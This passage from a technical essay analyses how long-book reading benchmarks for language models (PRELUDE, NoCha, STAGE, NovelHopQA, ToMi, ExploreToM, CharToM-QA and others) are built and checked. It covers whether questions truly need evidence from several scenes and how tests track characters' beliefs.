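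Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the items need evidence from several parts of the book. That matches the share of items not labeled as local contradictions (701 of 795), and more than half of those 701 are consistent prequels. A reader has to check the whole book for conflicts to be sure that a prequel is consistent, but this is a different task from combining scene 1 with scene 9 to work out what Tom believes. A model can also get a consistent item right just by detecting no conflict. The 267 global contradictions, about a third of the test, are a better guide to how much PRELUDE tests reasoning across scenes.

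Some of the judgments depend on tone. In one prequel, a hermit teaches a general from *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* to march at magical speed. Nothing in the plot rules this out, but the annotators judged it out of place in a largely realistic historical novel. The published counts do not separate such cases from contradictions of plot or motive.

After training, the annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If that figure refers to the choice between consistent and contradictory, it corresponds to the same answer on roughly 89% of items. Many of the remaining disputes had no clear solution. For example, one prequel implied that a monk was about 120 years old in the main story, and the annotators couldn't settle whether that was too old in a novel where several people over 100 are still good fighters.

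Three other people who knew the books answered 100 of the items and scored 81.7. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 on all 795. Both figures are F1 scores averaged over the two possible answers, so a model that always gives the same answer scores badly. The comparison hardly changes on the humans' 100 items, where the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.0. Because the sample was only 100 items, the humans' accuracy of 82% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way.

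The more serious problem is that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 65.1 without any text from the books. In the basic runs, models received only instructions and five worked examples. Other runs supplied many more examples but still no book text. Yu and colleagues also trained a model on the task first and tested it in two runs, one of which included no book text. Other runs used a retrieval system that supplied forty excerpts, about 20,000 tokens, and OpenAI's DeepResearch could search the web. No run included a whole book. The gap is therefore between people who had read the novels (81.7) and a model working from memory (65.1), and it doesn't show how well the same model would do with the whole book in its context.

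Excerpts raised GPT-4o's score from 57.8 to 62.9 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65.1 to 60.7. Models given excerpts often rejected prequels over minor or debatable inconsistencies. A model can score higher closed-book than with excerpts even when the book itself is useful, because the excerpts may omit the scenes that matter and draw attention to irrelevant ones.

Yu and colleagues also checked by hand whether correct answers rested on sound reasoning. The table gives percentages for the 100 items that people answered. For models with several runs, the answer score is an average, while the reasoning score comes from the most accurate run.

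| Who answered | Access to the book | Correct answer | Correct answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Knew the book | 82 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 68.7 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 65.0 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Excerpts | 66.0 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Excerpts | 66.3 | 47 |
| Qwen3-235B | Excerpts | 64.0 | 45 |
| DeepResearch | Web search | 63 | 51 |

Humans led the models by 13 to 19 points on answers and by 28 to 36 on reasoning. Guessing could explain much of the difference between these gaps, since each item has only two possible answers. A model that reasoned soundly about 43 of 100 items and guessed on the rest would get 71 or 72 right on average, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Minimal pairs would have made lucky guesses less common, but PRELUDE doesn't use them.

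To compare how well benchmarks resist memory, Yu and colleagues calculate how much of the range between guessing and human performance a model leaves unused when it has no text:

room left = (human score − closed-book score) ÷ (human score − chance score)

For GPT-4o, this gives 31% on ∞Bench's four-option questions (assuming that humans would score 100%), 36% on NoCha's public sample and 81% on PRELUDE, where it got 56% of answers right. Memory therefore helped GPT-4o much less on PRELUDE than on the other two. But the result depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.7% leaves only 42% of the range on PRELUDE, because a model that remembers a novel well can reason about a new prequel without being given the text. A newer model therefore needs its own closed-book run before its PRELUDE score can be interpreted.

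## Writing questions that need several scenes, and checking that they do

Even if a model has never seen a novel before, it may be able to answer a question about it from a single page. Suppose that in scene 20 of the letter story, Tom shouts that he watched Mara put the letter in the piano. A model could then explain his accusation from that scene alone, although the question still seems to need scene 1. Question writers can miss this because they know the whole story and think of the scenes they meant to connect, so the test maker has to check how little of the story is enough to answer each question.

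### How a wide question turns out to be narrow

The question "Does Tom know where the letter is when the guests arrive?" seems to require scene 1, where he learns the hiding place, and scene 9, where Ines moves the letter. The table shows what a reader would probably answer after reading different sets of scenes.

| Scenes the reader has | Likely answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, he saw Mara hide it in the piano | No |
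| 9 | No, he was away when Ines moved it | Yes |
| 20 | No, he opens the piano and finds it empty | Yes |
| 1 and 9 | No, he thinks it is in the piano, but it is in the desk | Yes |

Either scene 9 or scene 20 alone is enough to answer "no" correctly. Asking both where Tom thinks the letter is and where it really is would fix the question. A single scene still answers each half, but a reader who hasn't seen scene 20 needs both of those scenes to get both halves right. The test maker can withhold scene 20 by setting a checkpoint, a marked point in the story, and asking the question as of that point. If the checkpoint is at the end of scene 19, the model never receives scene 20, in which Tom finds the piano empty.

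Novels also recount the same events more than once. A detective goes over the whole case in the last chapter, or one character tells another what happened while she was away. Any such recap can make a cross-scene question answerable from a single passage.

False claims have a weakness of their own, because one wrong detail is enough to reject them. Karpinska and colleagues give the example of a false claim about a thriller, that Levi promises Grace that he will kill anyone who hurts her and that Grace calls him to help dispose of a body. She calls his brother Tyson instead. Tyson's later remark that he dumped a body for her is enough to reject the claim, whereas confirming a true claim with two parts would require evidence for both.

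The opposite mistake is to think that one passage settles a question when it doesn't. Another of their claims, about a murder mystery set on a train, is that none of the writers on board joined a trip to a gorge, because they had to stay for a festival event. One passage describes chairs set out for the festival while the other passengers go sailing, and Claude 3 Opus accepted the claim because of it. But Juliet, also a writer, went on the trip. A question writer who had only that passage would have recorded the wrong answer.

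### A procedure for each question

The work on a single question has four steps:

1. Write the question and its answer, or have a model generate them.
2. List the scenes that the answer depends on, and note what each one contributes. These scenes are the gold evidence.
3. Ask the question with less text, and rewrite or drop it if the answer still comes out right.
4. Give the question to a second reader who knows the book and has not seen the answer.

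The third step combines several checks. A model given only the gold scenes should answer correctly; if it doesn't, the list of scenes is incomplete. If the tester removes any one of those scenes, the model should fail. It is safer to repeat this removal check with the whole book, since another scene may contain the same information. The tester should also run the model with only the excerpt that best matches the question, and closed-book, with no text. A question with three gold scenes therefore takes nine runs: one with all three scenes, three with one missing from the list, three with one missing from the book, one with the best excerpt and one with no text.

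A model can guess correctly from too little text, so the runs with missing evidence need repeating, especially for true-or-false questions. A wrong answer may also come from a weak model rather than missing evidence, so only a model that answers correctly with the full gold evidence can show that less evidence is not enough.

Second readers are most useful if they answer the question before seeing the proposed answer and evidence, and then say which scenes they relied on. Readers who see the proposed answer and evidence first will find it easy to agree with both, and may never notice that the question can be answered from fewer scenes.

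### How readers built NoCha

NoCha first measured how scores depend on evidence scope. Karpinska and colleagues recruited 23 people who had recently read new fiction, 18 of them through a freelance platform, and asked each to write about books they had already finished, rather than choosing the books first. These readers wrote 1,001 minimal pairs on 67 books, four of them classics. The books average 127,000 tokens and range from 49,000 to 336,000.

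For each pair, the reader wrote a true statement about the events or characters, then a false one about the same point, and briefly explained why each was true or false. Anyone who could establish that one was true also had to be able to establish that the other was false. NoCha's project page gives an example from the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, an expert called Nusis cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and in the false claim she can. The reader explains that the object is actually the cure for a poison, not a key.

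That example also shows why the writer's explanation doesn't determine the claim's scope. A reader needs the later discovery about the cure to understand why Nusis fails, but the claim is only that she fails. If the book contains a scene in which she admits defeat, that scene would be enough to check the claim.

In about 30% of the pairs, a model generated one claim and a person wrote the other, sometimes editing the model's claim as well. Writers produced six to ten pairs an hour, and the dataset cost $3,330 to make. Running the commercial models on it cost about $8,000.

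To check the labels, Karpinska and colleagues hired new readers of six of the books to judge 152 claims. They agreed with the writers on 148 of them, or 97.4%. This figure also serves as the human score, but it is based on single claims, while the models' headline scores are based on pairs. If the 152 claims formed 76 complete pairs, people got at least 72 pairs (94.7%) right. GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, got 55.8%. Two of the researchers then went through every pair and resolved unclear or subjective cases.

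### What the scope labels showed

Annotators separately checked the scope of 121 pairs of claims from eight books. They decided whether a reader could judge each pair from one or two sentences, from a single longer passage, or only by reasoning over the whole book. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs, 39.7% needed a longer passage, and 47.9% needed the whole book. More than half therefore needed no more than one passage, even though people who had read the books wrote the claims for a test of book-length reasoning.

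The table gives the percentage of pairs that models judged correctly. The first score pools six commercial models that received the whole book. The other three are for GPT-4o when it received only excerpts chosen by BM25, a standard search method that ranks excerpts by the words they share with the claim.

| Evidence scope | Pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 25 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
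|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 59.8 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| One passage | 48 | 47.6 | 22.9 | 43.8 | 45.8 |
| Whole book | 58 | 41.6 | 25.9 | 29.3 | 41.4 |

Scores fall as scope widens, but the sample is small. The 59.8% comes from 15 pairs, for which the six models gave 82 verdicts, 49 of them correct. If those verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. If the models all tended to fail on the same pairs, the effective sample size would be closer to 15, and the margin closer to 25 points. The 18-point drop from sentence to whole book is therefore good reason to suspect that scope affects scores, but the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect well.

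For cross-scene questions, the comparison between one passage and the whole book matters more. That gap is only 6 points, which is within the margin of error even if every verdict was independent. The categories also don't correspond exactly to scenes, because a long passage can run across a scene break. Some of the passage-level pairs may therefore be cross-scene questions about adjacent scenes.

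Nobody matched the three groups for other sources of difficulty. Claims that need the whole book may also be vaguer, rely more on inference or come from harder books. The last possibility matters because genre made about as much difference as scope did. Across the full dataset, the six models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction (set in altered versions of our world or invented ones), and each model followed this order. With only eight books in the scope sample, a couple of fantasy novels with many whole-book claims could produce part of the scope gap.

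Karpinska and colleagues suggest that a model can rely on existing knowledge when a story has a realistic setting, while a fantasy novel has its own rules. Two other possible causes they name are that hard claims may be easier to write for some kinds of book, and that the speculative novels were the longest, at 148,000 tokens on average. Length can't explain the whole pattern, since models did better on the historical novels (133,000 tokens) than on the shorter contemporary ones (115,000).

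### Excerpts as a test of scope

The runs with excerpts offer some independent support for the labels. Going from five excerpts to 25 nearly doubled GPT-4o's score on passage-level pairs but added only two correct pairs out of 58 in the whole-book group. That group improved noticeably only with 50 excerpts. This pattern would fit if the pairs labelled as needing the whole book do draw on more scattered evidence.

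However, "whole book" is better read as meaning that the evidence lies in several distant places, since it can't mean that every chapter matters. Given fifty excerpts, which made up 17% of a book on average, GPT-4o got 24 of the 58 whole-book pairs right. Some of these were lucky guesses, but the six models had about the same success rate with complete novels.

With five excerpts, GPT-4o had one of the lowest scores in the table, close to the 25% that guessing would give. It wasn't guessing, since over the full dataset it judged 90.0% of the false claims correctly but only 33.7% of the true ones. It seems to have rejected claims when the excerpts contained no evidence for them, and scoring by pairs penalises this bias heavily.

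Karpinska and colleagues attribute the poor results on whole-book pairs to the order of the excerpts, which the search method sorted by relevance rather than by position in the book. That order would cause problems in the letter story, where "the letter is in the desk" and "the letter is in the piano" are both true at some point. But the necessary excerpts may also have been missing, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. A tester could separate them by putting the same excerpts in book order and rerunning the questions.

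### NoCha after 2024

In the published results, Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4%, second to GPT-4o, and no open model did better than chance. In November 2024, the NoCha team added 164 pairs from 13 more books and used them to test the models that had done better than chance.

The 2024 scores come from models that are long out of date, so they don't show whether current models still do worse on wider questions. Testing current models on the public sample is a poor way to find out, because its classic novels were most likely in their training data.

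A near-perfect score on any version of the test would not show that scope has no effect, either. When a model gets nearly everything right, its scores on narrow and wide questions have to be close, so the test can no longer detect an effect of scope. To find out whether the gap persists, someone would need to label more of the private pairs by scope and run current models on them.

### STAGE: a map of the story that the model never sees

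NoCha's writers often produced narrow questions when they were aiming for wide ones, and models tend to do this even more. In a pilot on five screenplays, *STAGE* had a model write questions directly from the script, and only 26% used evidence from more than one scene.

One remedy is to work from a condensed version of the book. *CLIPPER* (2025) has models write true and false claims from outlines and summaries, which bring distant events close together. However, the claims can only concern what the outline includes. *CLIPPER* gives this as the likely reason models' scores on its claims differ from their scores on NoCha, whose human writers often asked about details that such outlines omit.

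*STAGE* instead builds a detailed map of each story and writes the questions from the map. It uses 151 screenplays, 109 in English and 42 in Chinese, for films from 1931 to 2023. The scripts average about 30,000 words and 151 scenes each. Screenplays suit this purpose because the scriptwriter usually marks where each scene starts, whereas someone working from a novel has to decide where the scenes start.

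The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro builds the map in stages. It first splits the script into scenes and extracts events, each tied to the lines that support it. It then groups the events of a scene into episodes, each with a setup, a development and an outcome. Next it links episodes in different scenes when one causes, enables, continues, resolves, reverses or reveals another. Finally it joins linked episodes into storylines, which record what triggers each change and the state before and after it. English scripts average about 175 episodes and ten storylines. The map also records what each character knows at each point.

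In the letter story, Mara hiding the letter would be one episode, and Ines moving it would be another that reverses the first. A storyline about the letter would run from the state where Tom is right about its location, through the move, to the state where he is wrong. A question writer can follow that storyline and ask what happened between scenes 1 and 20 to make Tom's accusation unfair. The map lists the supporting scenes from the start, so nobody has to reconstruct the evidence afterwards. The models under test never see the map.

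The table compares questions written directly from the script with questions written from the map, for the same five screenplays.

| Measure | From the script | From the map |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between pieces of evidence, as a share of the script | 9.2% | 46.5% |
| Separate facts to combine | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Questions using more than one scene | 26.0% | 84.0% |
| Items that the script supports | 62.5% | 94.2% |

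The improvement in the last row may be as valuable as the wider span. More than a third of the items that the model wrote straight from the script failed a check against it. With the map, experts needed 1.8 minutes to verify an item, down from 5.4, and their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.62 to 0.80. Part of that agreement may come from everyone starting with the same proposed evidence, which makes it a weaker check than agreement between two readers working independently.

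Even with the map, 16% of the pilot questions did not use more than one scene. For the finished benchmark, seven annotators with experience in screenwriting, directing or script consulting reviewed every candidate cross-scene question, and 5,010 remained. The largest of the six question types, with 1,207 questions, asks the model to locate "the relevant scene or scenes" and identify something there, so some of these questions could be answerable from one scene. Anyone who uses the overall score to measure reasoning across scenes should look at this type separately.

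The map also limits which connections the questions can test. The model considers direct links only between episodes at most eight scenes apart, about 5% of an average script. In the letter story, scenes 1 and 9 are just close enough to be linked directly, but scenes 9 and 20 can be connected only through scenes in between. The map could easily miss the connection between a gun's appearance in the first act and its next mention in the third, although a cross-scene test should include such connections.

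### Dropping questions that one excerpt can answer

Researchers can also generate many questions and discard the narrow ones. Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026) did this in *Narrative World Model*, while testing a memory system for fiction writers at the company Pocket FM. They used five serialised books of 50 chapters each, which are not public. GPT-5.5 wrote questions meant to need several chapters. For each question, a search system then picked the best-matching 360-word excerpt, and the question stayed only if that excerpt could not support the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 checked that each remaining question's answer was correct and depended on at least two chapters, which left 176 questions.

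One of them asks how a confession in chapter 11 changes the explanation for the main character's childhood obesity. Chapter 1 attributes the obesity to a wrong prescription, and the confession reveals that someone caused it on purpose to spoil her chances of marriage. A short excerpt from chapter 11 might well reveal that it was deliberate, but it probably wouldn't include the original explanation.

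The filter takes little compute and needs no map, but it tests only the excerpt that the search system ranks first, and the search system can be wrong. For example, "Where did Mara hide the letter?" is a sentence-level question, but if the text says only that she slid an envelope under the lid of the Steinway, the search may return another page about letters, and the filter keeps the question. The filter therefore removes questions whose answers are easy to find, and these only partly overlap with the questions that one passage can answer. It also keeps a question that needs 800 consecutive words of one scene. To catch these cases, a tester could test the question on every scene separately, or at least on each gold scene.

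Saifullah and colleagues rely on the second model to catch what the filter misses. But that model works from the evidence it is shown, so it may miss a third chapter that repeats all of it. They confirmed that the recorded evidence was sufficient by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the full text of the gold chapters, from which it answered all 176 questions correctly. Giving the model only one of the two gold chapters would show whether both were necessary.

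A filter of this kind also biases the results against any system that resembles the filter. An ordinary retrieval system answered only 17.6% of the 176 questions correctly, but it also answered only 19.8% of 96 control questions that required just one chapter. Its low score on the 176 questions therefore doesn't prove that they need several chapters, since most of its errors evidently had some other cause.

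For a second, public set of 576 questions, Saifullah and colleagues used a simpler rule. They counted a question as needing several chapters if its recorded evidence came from at least two, and 110 questions qualified. Because the rule is based on where the question writer found support, it would also count a question for which a careful writer cited two chapters that each contain the whole answer, even though either chapter would be enough.

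### NovelHopQA: counting steps

Many test designers describe their questions by the number of steps, or "hops", needed to reach the answer. *NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has 4,000 questions on 83 public-domain novels, with 1,000 each for one, two, three and four steps.

Building a question starts with a keyword that matters to the plot and occurs at least 50 times, such as a character's name. A program picks a paragraph that contains it, and GPT-4o writes a question about that paragraph. Then a model picks a new keyword from the text so far, and the program finds another paragraph that contains both keywords. GPT-4o replaces the old question with one that draws on both paragraphs. Two more rounds produce a question that draws on four paragraphs. All four come from one continuous stretch of the novel, 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens long, and the tested model receives that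 stretch.

Gupta and colleagues first gave seven models only the chosen paragraphs and discarded every question that any model got wrong. Ten students checked a sample and agreed in about 95% of cases that the question needed exactly the stated number of steps. This agreement would be more convincing if the students had counted the steps themselves instead of judging a number already assigned when the question was constructed.

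The table shows the average accuracy of the seven models in percent.

| Length of text (tokens) | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 86.4 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 73.8 |
| 96,000 | 83.5 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| 128,000 | 81.7 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 68.9 |

More steps and more text both lower the score, and the two effects hardly interact. Going from one step to four lowers it by about 13 points at both 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The second paragraph causes the largest drop, and the third and fourth add little. OpenAI's o1 had the best score on four-step questions at the greatest length, 78.8%.

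The number of steps in a NovelHopQA question seems to reflect mainly how many paragraphs a model has to find, so the falling scores probably don't show a limit on reasoning. When models were given only the chosen paragraphs, before any questions were discarded, they averaged 94.2% on one-step questions and 93.2% on four-step ones. Combining four paragraphs was therefore barely harder than reading one. The difficulty appeared when the models had to pick the paragraphs out of a long text.

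Even that may be an overestimate. If a model needed all four paragraphs and each was as hard to find as the one in a one-step question, accuracy at 64,000 tokens would fall to about 56% (0.864 to the fourth power), but it was 73.8%. Failures may cluster on certain questions, or finding one paragraph may help with the next. But some four-step questions may also be answerable with fewer than four paragraphs. The program chooses paragraphs that share keywords, and two paragraphs that mention the same character may be unrelated in the plot.

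### Why the number of steps does not give the scope

A step is a piece of reasoning, while scope is an amount of text, so a question can need many steps but little text, or the reverse. Suppose scene 9 of the letter story mentions that Ines locks the desk, that its key hangs with the cellar keys, and that the cook carries the cellar keys. "Who could open the desk?" takes three steps within one scene. "Does anyone tell Tom about the move before the guests arrive?" takes almost no reasoning, but confirming that the answer is no means reading every scene from 9 to the guests' arrival. A list of gold paragraphs can't represent that evidence, because the evidence is that nobody tells him in any of those scenes.

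The word "step" also means different things in different tests, so a three-step question in one may be a one-step question in another. Gupta and colleagues count paragraphs, *STAGE* counts separate facts, and Saifullah and colleagues count chapters.

The 46.5% figure in *STAGE* measures how far apart the relevant scenes are, not how many scenes a question needs. A question about the first and last scenes of a film would score nearly 100%, even though those two scenes are enough to answer it.

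For each question, a test maker can record how many scenes hold the evidence, how far apart the first and last of them are, and whether the reader has to check that nothing in between changes the answer. This takes little extra work and lets a tester compare questions that differ in only one of these respects, such as two-scene questions with adjacent scenes and two-scene questions with scenes half a book apart.

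## Questions about what characters know and believe

The question "Where does Tom think the letter is?" tests what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, want and feel. Many theory-of-mind tests for language models copy experiments with young children and use very short stories. A test based on a long story takes more preparation, because a character may learn something in any scene.

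### First-order, second-order and false beliefs

A first-order belief question is about what a character thinks about the world, such as where Tom thinks the letter is. A second-order belief question is about what one character thinks another believes, such as where Ines thinks Tom will look. A belief is false when it doesn't match the facts at that point in the story. False beliefs make the best questions, because a model can get every question about a true belief right by reporting the facts and ignoring the character.

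In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018), Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues wrote questions about stories of four to seven sentences. They adapted the Sally-Anne experiment, in which children watch Anne move an object while Sally is out of the room, then say where Sally will look for it. In the stories below, Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry, and the right answers depend on what Sally sees.

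| Question | Sally stays | Sally leaves before the move | Sally leaves, then returns after Anne has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| Where will Sally look? | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

The questions about the milk's first and real locations are controls. A model that always answers "fridge" gets the second-order question right in two of the three stories, but it fails the question about the real location.

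None of the four neural networks tested in 2018 reached the required 95% accuracy across the whole set. One usually answered the second-order question correctly but did poorly on the first-order one, although people find second-order questions harder. This may be because, in the table's two stories where Sally leaves, the second-order answers are the same but the first-order answers differ. When Nematzadeh and colleagues altered the data so that the first-order answers also matched, the network got nearly everything right. A good score on second-order questions is therefore weak evidence of understanding if a simple rule produces the same answers.

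### Keeping a ledger for each character

For a long story, the test maker needs a record for each character of what the character learned, in which scene and how. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) describes software that keeps such records, for example one of what Bob believes and another of what Bob thinks Alice believes, and answers each question from the matching record. The records in *STAGE* distinguish what a character witnessed, took part in, heard from someone else, inferred or does not know.

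A test maker can set a belief question in five steps:

1. For each scene, note who is present and what each of them could see or hear.
2. Enter each relevant fact in the ledger of every character who learns it, with the scene and the way they learned it.
3. Choose a checkpoint and ignore all later entries.
4. Write a question whose answer follows from the remaining entries.
5. Reread the scenes between the character's last relevant entry and the checkpoint, in case something there would have changed the character's mind.

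Tom's ledger for the letter story is short.

| Scene | Event | Tom's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara hides the letter in the piano | Witnessed |
| 9 | Ines moves it to the desk | Does not know |
| 14 | The narrator reveals that Ines wrote it | Does not know, because the narrator tells only the reader |
| 20 | The piano is empty | Witnessed; he infers that Mara took the letter |

At the checkpoint ending scene 19, Tom thinks the letter is in the piano. At the end of scene 20, he thinks Mara knows where it is, which answers a second-order question. But the ledgers don't show where Ines thinks Tom will look, because the story doesn't show whether she knows he saw the hiding place. The test maker should drop that question, even if it sounds natural.

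*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful check for belief questions. It counts a question as interesting only if the answer depends on which character it asks about. "Where does Tom think the letter is?" passes at the end of scene 19, because the answer for Ines would be different (the desk). "Does Tom know that the house has a piano?" fails, because everyone in the house knows that.

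Fiction also makes the ledger's entries uncertain. A character may hear a lie and not believe it, or be in the room without paying attention. The ledger should therefore record whether the character believed what they heard, and the test maker should avoid questions that depend on an entry that careful readers disagree about.

### What short belief tests leave out

Sclar and colleagues made short tests much harder with a system called ExploreToM. A program builds each story from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact in private. Some characters watch in secret, and others miss an event because they are distracted. The program updates every character's beliefs after each action, so it can determine the answers without a language model. It also searches for sequences of actions that lead the tested model to give wrong answers.

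On first-order questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% in one group of stories where characters moved objects between containers and rooms. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% in a group with secret observers and distracted characters. These scores are evidence that the models had serious weaknesses in 2024, but they don't measure how often the models would fail on ordinary stories, because the search selected stories that caused failures. In stories with only casual private conversations and no hidden observers, GPT-4o scored 77%.

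Even these stories differ from novels. They contain few events, and each event that matters is stated plainly on its own. The benchmark scores come from models reading a bare list of actions rather than finished prose. The 2018 stories simplify further by letting anyone who enters a room see where the object is. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), another test about people moving between places, states in its instructions that characters can see each other move only when they are in the same place. Novels don't give readers such rules, and a character in the same room as the letter might still not know that it is in the piano.

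The characters in these stories also have no past. Sally looks in the fridge because she last saw the milk there, and nothing else about her affects the answer. If Mara denied taking the letter, Tom would decide whether to believe her based on how she had treated him in earlier scenes, and a test with seven-sentence stories can't include questions like that.

Training can raise scores on short tests too. After further training on ExploreToM's stories, Llama-3.1-8B gained 27 points on ToMi, an older Sally-Anne-style test. A high score on such a test may therefore mean that a model was trained on similar stories.

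### Tests with characters from published fiction

*TVShowGuess* (2022) was an early attempt to include a character's past. It hides the speakers' names in scenes from television shows, and the model must identify each speaker. More than 60% of the cases require knowledge of the characters' earlier experiences. But the task covers much more than belief, since a model can also recognise a speaker by style or personality.

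Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*, asked whether a character's history matters. Their benchmark, CharToM-QA, has 1,035 questions about characters in 20 classic novels. GPT-4o and four literature specialists created the questions and answers from notes that users of reading apps had attached to particular passages. Only 201 questions are about beliefs. The others are about emotions (463), intentions (220) and desires (151).

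Eight people who held or were studying for a PhD answered 150 of the questions, each with four options. Each question went to one person who had read the book and one who hadn't. They first answered from a short passage, then could change their answer after seeing about 2,000 tokens of surrounding text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A question is indirect if its answer doesn't appear explicitly in the supplied text, even in other words.

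| Who answered | All 150, short passage | All 150, longer passage | 104 indirect, short passage | 104 indirect, longer passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who had read the book | 59.3 | 62.0 | 54.8 | 60.6 |
| People who had not | 41.3 | 48.7 | 33.7 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.3 | 42.0 | 45.1 | 37.5 |
| o1 | 51.3 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 50.4 | 40.2 |

With the longer passage, people who had read the book scored 13 points higher than people who hadn't, and the whole difference came from the indirect questions. On the other 46 questions, the first group got 30 right and the second got 31. Both groups saw the same text, so this is good evidence that many of the indirect questions depend on the rest of the novel.

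The comparison between people and models is less clear. No model received a whole novel, but the prompt named the book, so the models could draw on what they had memorized of it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason the longer passage didn't help the models. With the short passage, DeepSeek-R1 was only five points behind the people who had read the book, well within the margin of error for 150 questions. The wrong options may also have put the models at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o could base them on mistakes that models had made when answering in their own words.

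Even people who knew the books answered 62% of the questions correctly. Some of the answers may be debatable, since each began as one reader's note. In a check of 100 notes, annotators found 13 open to interpretation and 7 inappropriate.

*EvolvTrip* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LitCharToM, a set of 2,539 four-option questions on 20 novels and plays, built to test longer narratives. But instead of the book, the model receives a plot summary and a description of the scene, which together average 2,109 tokens. A longer version adds summaries of earlier parts of the plot and averages 4,524 tokens, though a few very long items raise that average and the median is 2,894.

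The summaries can also reveal the answers. One item asks what Siddhartha intends in his spiritual journey, and the correct option is that he seeks a deeper understanding of Atman, the true self, beyond words and rituals. The supplied summary already states that he wants to understand the self and the universe more deeply. Adding the earlier summaries to the current plot raised GPT-4o's score only slightly, from 70.9% to 72.4%, and lowered the score of the small model Qwen3-8B from 57.4% to 52.8%.

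Yang and colleagues also gave the models a ledger of the character's beliefs, feelings, desires and intentions, which raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 70.7% to 74.4%. This is weak evidence that a ledger improves reasoning, because GPT-4o had used records of the same kind to write the questions. The ledger for the Siddhartha item includes his desire to know Atman "beyond words and rituals", which nearly matches the correct option. LitCharToM also has no questions about what one character thinks another believes.

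So neither benchmark tests whether a model can follow a character's beliefs through a full novel when given the text. Fiction.liveBench, covered in a later section, also includes questions about beliefs.

### Updating a character's state between checkpoints

*STAGE* follows 434 film characters through 2,925 checkpoints, an average of nearly seven per character. At each checkpoint, the model lists the character's current goals, knowledge, relationships, identity and constraints, and what has changed since the last checkpoint.

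In *August: Osage County*, for example, Barbara has confronted Violet Weston, apologised and taken her hand by scene 16, so she wants to reconcile. In scene 55 she orders a search for Violet's pills and takes charge of the household. By scene 75 she has learned that Violet withheld important information, and she leaves. A correct update has to drop the wish to reconcile, even though she had it earlier.

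For this task, the model receives observations about a character and a description of the character's previous state, rather than the screenplay itself. A separate step collects the observations by going through the scenes since the last checkpoint in pieces of at most 600 tokens. In one setting, the description is a correct one approved by reviewers. In the other, it is the model's own answer from the previous checkpoint, so anything the model left out of that answer may stay missing.

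Coverage is the share of the reference facts that the model's answer expresses, with half credit for partial matches. The contradiction rate is the share of the model's claims that conflict with the script. Each cell below gives the percentage with a correct previous state, then the percentage with the model's own previous state.

| Model | Current facts covered | Changes covered | Current facts contradicted | Changes contradicted |
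|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.5 / 72.1 | 78.8 / 76.5 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 4.1 / 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.2 / 65.4 | 73.5 / 71.0 | 0.35 / 0.38 | 4.8 / 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 70.4 | 0.97 / 0.67 | 6.6 / 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.6 / 47.1 | 52.3 / 44.8 | 1.85 / 2.30 | 11.2 / 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.2 / 36.5 | 42.5 / 31.0 | 2.60 / 3.80 | 15.1 / 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.1 / 29.4 | 36.8 / 23.2 | 3.10 / 4.90 | 18.5 / 23.8 |

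Most errors are omissions. GPT-5.5 missed about a quarter of the current facts, while fewer than one in 200 of its claims about the current state contradicted the script. *STAGE* calls this silent forgetting. Small models also make many false claims about what has changed. When Llama-3.1-8B worked from its own previous answers, nearly a quarter of the changes it reported contradicted the script.

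The small models' coverage was 11 to 14 points lower when they worked from their own previous answers instead of the correct previous state. Coverage can drop abruptly. For one character, a model covered all the reference facts about an interval when it had the correct previous state, but only a quarter of the current facts and none of the changes when it had its own previous answer. The stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, lost about three points on average, and the margin of error included zero.

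A model can omit a reference fact without having forgotten it. It can list up to eight current facts, and the reference averages fewer than three per checkpoint, so it has enough room. But it may choose true facts that the reference leaves out, which lowers its coverage. A correct previous state shows the model which facts the reference includes, and the model can copy those that still hold. Losing this guidance may explain some of the difference between the two settings.

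The scores combine knowledge with goals, relationships and other entries, so they don't measure how well a model tracks beliefs in particular. To measure that, someone would have to score the knowledge entries separately.

### Speaking as a character who knows only part of the story

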